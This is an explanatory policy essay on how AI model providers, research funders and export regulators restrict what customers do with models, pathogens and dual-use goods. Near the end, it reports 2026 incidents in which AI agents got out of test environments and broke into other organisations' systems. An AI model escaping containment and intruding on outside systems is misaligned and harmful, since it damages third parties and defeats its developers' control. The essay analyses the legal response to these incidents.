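| Hosted service, such as ChatGPT | Accounts, prompts and answers | Block the account, limit what the model will do or sue |

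Meta sent takedown requests in 2023, after the first Llama weights leaked. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up, as copies spread and some recipients contested the requests.

A provider that hosts its own model can enforce its terms without going to court. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to imitate Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president, in conversations with voters. However, providers do not enforce all their terms this way. Henderson and Lemley found that models gave medical, legal and financial advice even though the terms restricted it. To enforce such terms consistently, a provider would have to monitor conversations that may be confidential. A banned customer can also open another account, as the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's complaint suggest.

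The provider also decides for itself what counts as a breach. Henderson and Lemley describe companies using their terms to intimidate researchers looking for flaws in their models. A user who unfairly loses an account may have no independent body to appeal to.

A supplier like Anthropic keeps some influence after delivering a model's weights, because the weights do not improve and the customer will eventually want a newer model. That influence is weaker if the customer can buy a comparable model elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns.

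## Dual-use research and export rules: the administrative record

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed about what a customer could do with a finished model. Governments have dealt with similar questions for decades, because some pathogen experiments and some ordinary exports can also help someone make a weapon. Officials in both fields try not to judge intentions. Research reviewers mostly ask what an experiment is likely to produce, while export officials ask what the seller knew and where the goods went.

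### Judging experiments by their likely results

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines dual-use research as research "conducted for legitimate purposes" whose results people could use for good or harm. A scientist therefore can't escape review by showing that the purpose is legitimate. The policy covered federally funded research in two categories. Research fell into Category 1 if it met three conditions:

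- It involved a listed pathogen or toxin. The list included the "select agents", which US law already regulates, and most other pathogens that require high-containment laboratories.
- Experts could reasonably anticipate one of nine results, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or is harder to treat.
- Someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat.

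Category 2 covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic and had a shorter list of four results. A result was "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They didn't have to be confident of it, but technically possible results that were highly unlikely did not count.

The lead scientist made the first assessment, a committee at the scientist's institution checked it, and the funding agency checked the committee's work. Category 2 proposals also went to a panel at the government department. The scientist's aim mattered mainly later, when reviewers weighed the research's benefits against its risks.

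This order makes sense because a virus that escapes from a laboratory is equally dangerous whether the scientist wanted a vaccine or a publication, and someone else may misuse the published results. Reviewers can also read the experimental plan and ask other experts what it will probably produce, but they have no comparable way to check a motive.

### The 2025 order and the new policy

President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. It also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. In September,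 Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy.

Meanwhile, the NIH had to decide which projects to suspend. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might fit the order's definition, then removed those they judged not dangerous. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, a senior official overruled the staff and ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, counted at least 22 affected tuberculosis awards, many of them for basic research on how the bacterium interacts with the immune system. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the microbiology society ASM (2025) objected that the suspensions covered research "long recognized as essential to public health".

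A rule based on results still leaves a lot to judgement, because someone has to decide how likely and how harmful a result must be before the rule applies, though officials don't have to guess what a tuberculosis researcher intends.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and was released eight days later. It drops the list of pathogens and applies to any biological agent. Federal agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven results, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. The word "seeks" lets a scientist's aim count against a project, but a harmless aim doesn't exempt it, because a substantial risk of the result is enough.

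Agencies may fund research that could only "potentially" produce such a result, but an independent body must first review it to ensure that it is not prohibited. The policy does not define "substantial risk", so it is hard to tell whether a project needs review or is prohibited. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the ASM says that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

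The new policy has replaced the 2024 one, but its review system is not yet fully in place. The government gave agencies 90 days to set up the independent body and either 120 or 180 days to issue guidance, depending on the passage. The 2025 suspension remains in force until both the body and the guidance exist, and neither seems to have been announced by early December 2026.

### Computational work

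The 2024 policy left purely computational research out of its binding rules. It encouraged institutions to oversee work that could produce models "directly enabling the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin, and to consider how to share the models' results and datasets responsibly. An opinion piece called for rules on AI tools and for the policy to cover privately funded work, according to an article by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

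The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit computational research either, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. It applies once someone proposes to make or modify a biological agent that a model has designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will monitor AI in biology but has not banned its use in hazardous projects. Neither policy would have covered the drug company whose software proposed toxic molecules, because the molecules were chemicals rather than biological agents and the company made none of them.

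This leaves a gap for AI, but the method might still transfer. A reviewer could ask whether experts would expect a proposed training run to produce a particular dangerous ability, whatever purpose the developer declared. The question would be easiest to answer for a model trained on narrow biological data. For a general-purpose model, experts would have to consider a vast number of abilities and might disagree about which ones more training would produce.

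### How often reviewers have intervened

According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the NIH had referred only four projects to its parent department for the highest level of review since 2018. Three went ahead after scientists changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding. Over roughly the same period, the NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved agents on the older dual-use list.

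Most work with a listed pathogen does not try to make it more dangerous, so these figures do not mean that the NIH missed hundreds of dangerous projects. They also do not show that it referred everything it should have. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the departmental panel could review only what a funding agency sent it, and that the rules then in force did not define "reasonably anticipated". One expert thought the phrase could mean that a dangerous result was more likely than not, while others might take it to mean that the result was certain. The NIH's infectious disease institute, which had made every referral up to then, wrote its own guidance telling staff to include doubtful cases.

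Outsiders have little evidence to settle the question because agencies report risks and safeguards to the White House but do not publish most of this information. GAO recommended that they publish more.

The 2026 policy adds stronger checks on what scientists declare. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal meets either definition, and the institution must certify that the proposal is accurate. A deliberately false answer can cost them federal life science funding for up to five years. The independent body may also audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year at random. If it audited the full 25%, a scientist who gave false answers on five proposals would have this chance of at least one audit:

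1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

That could be a real deterrent, although the auditor would still have to recognise the danger in the proposal. It helps that the auditor would be checking a prediction about an experiment, which other experts can assess, rather than a statement about the scientist's motives. But institutions that receive no federal money are only encouraged to follow the policy.

### What a seller must know

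Export law cannot avoid intent so easily, because the same machine tool can make car parts or missile parts. American rules therefore focus on what the seller knows. They define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials may infer it if a seller consciously disregarded facts or avoided learning them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls dual-use exports, gives sellers a list of "red flags", such as a product that does not suit the buyer's business or a buyer who declines the installation or training that normally comes with the product. A seller who sees a red flag must ask about it and should not proceed until the answer removes the concern. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally rely on what the buyer says.

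If data protection law used this standard, the hospital could not sell the depression detector to a company that makes only recruitment software and then claim it did not know the company's plans. A regulator could prove a breach from the company's website and the hospital's emails. A buyer with several lines of business would be harder to judge, since a large health software firm might have good reasons to want the detector and also own a recruitment product.

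In an end-use statement, the buyer names the goods, the recipient and the intended use, and typically promises not to resell the goods without permission. The statement does little to stop someone willing to lie, but it records who made the promise, and a false statement is easier to punish than the breach of a vague understanding. Under American law, each export violation can bring criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and civil penalties of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

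### Checking the buyer

BIS officials can also visit in person, both before granting a licence and after the goods arrive. The Commerce Department OIG, the department's internal watchdog, calls both kinds of visit end-use checks. Officials might find before licensing that the buyer's address is an empty office, or after delivery that a machine is missing from the factory named in the application.

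If BIS cannot complete a check, it may put the buyer on its Unverified List without proving misuse. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export restrictions lifted on 35 entities* explains that this can happen when a buyer cannot produce the goods for inspection or document what happened to them. Sellers then cannot use licence exceptions for that buyer and must obtain a signed statement even for goods that need no licence, according to the same law firm's *Exports restricted to 18 entities added to Unverified List*.

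If a buyer obstructs its checks, BIS can put the buyer on its Entity List, which imposes much stricter licensing. It did this to an Indian company, AR Sales, in September 2025. According to the Federal Register (2025) entry, the company diverted or tried to divert American goods to Russia, and its evasive behaviour prevented checks or made them inaccurate.

The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, to check defence exports. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*. That is still a high proportion, but it is not the share of all defence exports that are diverted, because officials choose deals that look risky and an unfavourable result may mean only that they could not confirm who the buyer was.

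The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives the most prominent official figure for dual-use goods, about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar 2025. This total shows that breaches can be expensive, but one large case can dominate it, and it doesn't measure how often checks fail. A recent law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on its end-use checks, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce required to annually report export licensing information to Congress*.

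A failed check also has no effect unless someone acts on it. In an audit of controls on Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, the Commerce Department OIG (2026) found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks. Staff did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable result, or complete enforcement action after a check they could not verify. BIS was imposing new controls quickly during this period, so the findings may not reflect its usual work.

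These checks would be much less useful for AI because model weights can be copied. An inspector who sees a machine tool in the right factory knows that it is not in a missile plant, but could not rule out other copies of a model after seeing its weights on the right server.

### The withdrawn control on model weights

The United States nevertheless tried to control exports of weights. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which also covered advanced chips. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. Published weights were exempt, and so were the unpublished weights of models less powerful than the best model with published weights.

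None of these conditions depended on the developer's purpose. BIS could estimate the computing used from the number of chips and how long they ran, and anyone could see whether the weights were public. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on hazardous biological data could fall far below the limit, and a very large model might be no more dangerous than a published one.

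The control was never really tested, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026) reports that BIS planned to formally rescind the rule in September 2026, at the end of the fiscal year. The administration now wants to promote exports of American AI, including models, to allied countries.

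### The AI Act's research exemption

Article 2(6) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption applies only if research is the sole purpose, so a university that later sells its research model to a hospital can no longer rely on it for that use. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, so that exemption ends at a fairly visible event, such as a product launch.

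A commercial developer would struggle to claim that it builds its main models only for science, so Article 2(8) is more useful to it. But that exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment.

The boundary became important in 2026, after AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In four cases Anthropic disclosed, it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the research exemption puts such tests beyond the Act's reach.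 On 4 December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

The lawyers can reasonably argue that the exemption applies if the models were not yet on the market. The developers meant to run laboratory tests, and breaking into a stranger's computer was not the models' intended purpose, so the definition of real-world testing fits badly. But laboratory work is presumably exempt because it stays in the laboratory, and these tests affected people who had no part in them. The exemption is also weaker for a model that was already on the market, because the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models include assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

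A regulator could settle much of this without examining motives, by checking release dates to see whether a model was on the market and network logs to see whether a test reached outside systems. The legal question is whether the exemption should depend on what the developer planned or on what happened.

### Controlling biological data by tier

Some researchers want to control access to hazardous data because fine-tuning on it can undo a developer's filtering. In February 2026, a group that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed in *Science* a system of Biosecurity Data Levels, modeled on the safety levels used for laboratories.

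The proposal sorts biological data into five levels, from 0 to 4. Most data would be at level 0 and stay open to everyone. Higher levels would have stricter controls and cover data that could teach a model how a virus's genes affect traits relevant to a pandemic. Depending on the level, a data holder might have to identify users, check that they have a legitimate need, or keep the data in a secure environment. The holder would still ask applicants about their purpose, but most of the protection would come from restricting who gets the data and where they can use it.

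One objection is that the system cannot recall data that is already public. Another is that the same measurements may help with vaccine design, so every barrier also slows useful research. During an outbreak, a delay of weeks could lead to deaths. Scientists at small institutions or in poorer countries may also find it harder to get approval than those at famous universities. A data holder could reduce these problems with quick decisions and free access to secure computers, but someone would have to pay for both.

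Assigning the levels may also be hard. A dataset that seems harmless by itself could reveal more when a developer combines it with others, and a better model might learn more from the same data a few years later. The system would need regular reviews, but raising a dataset's level would not affect copies already downloaded.
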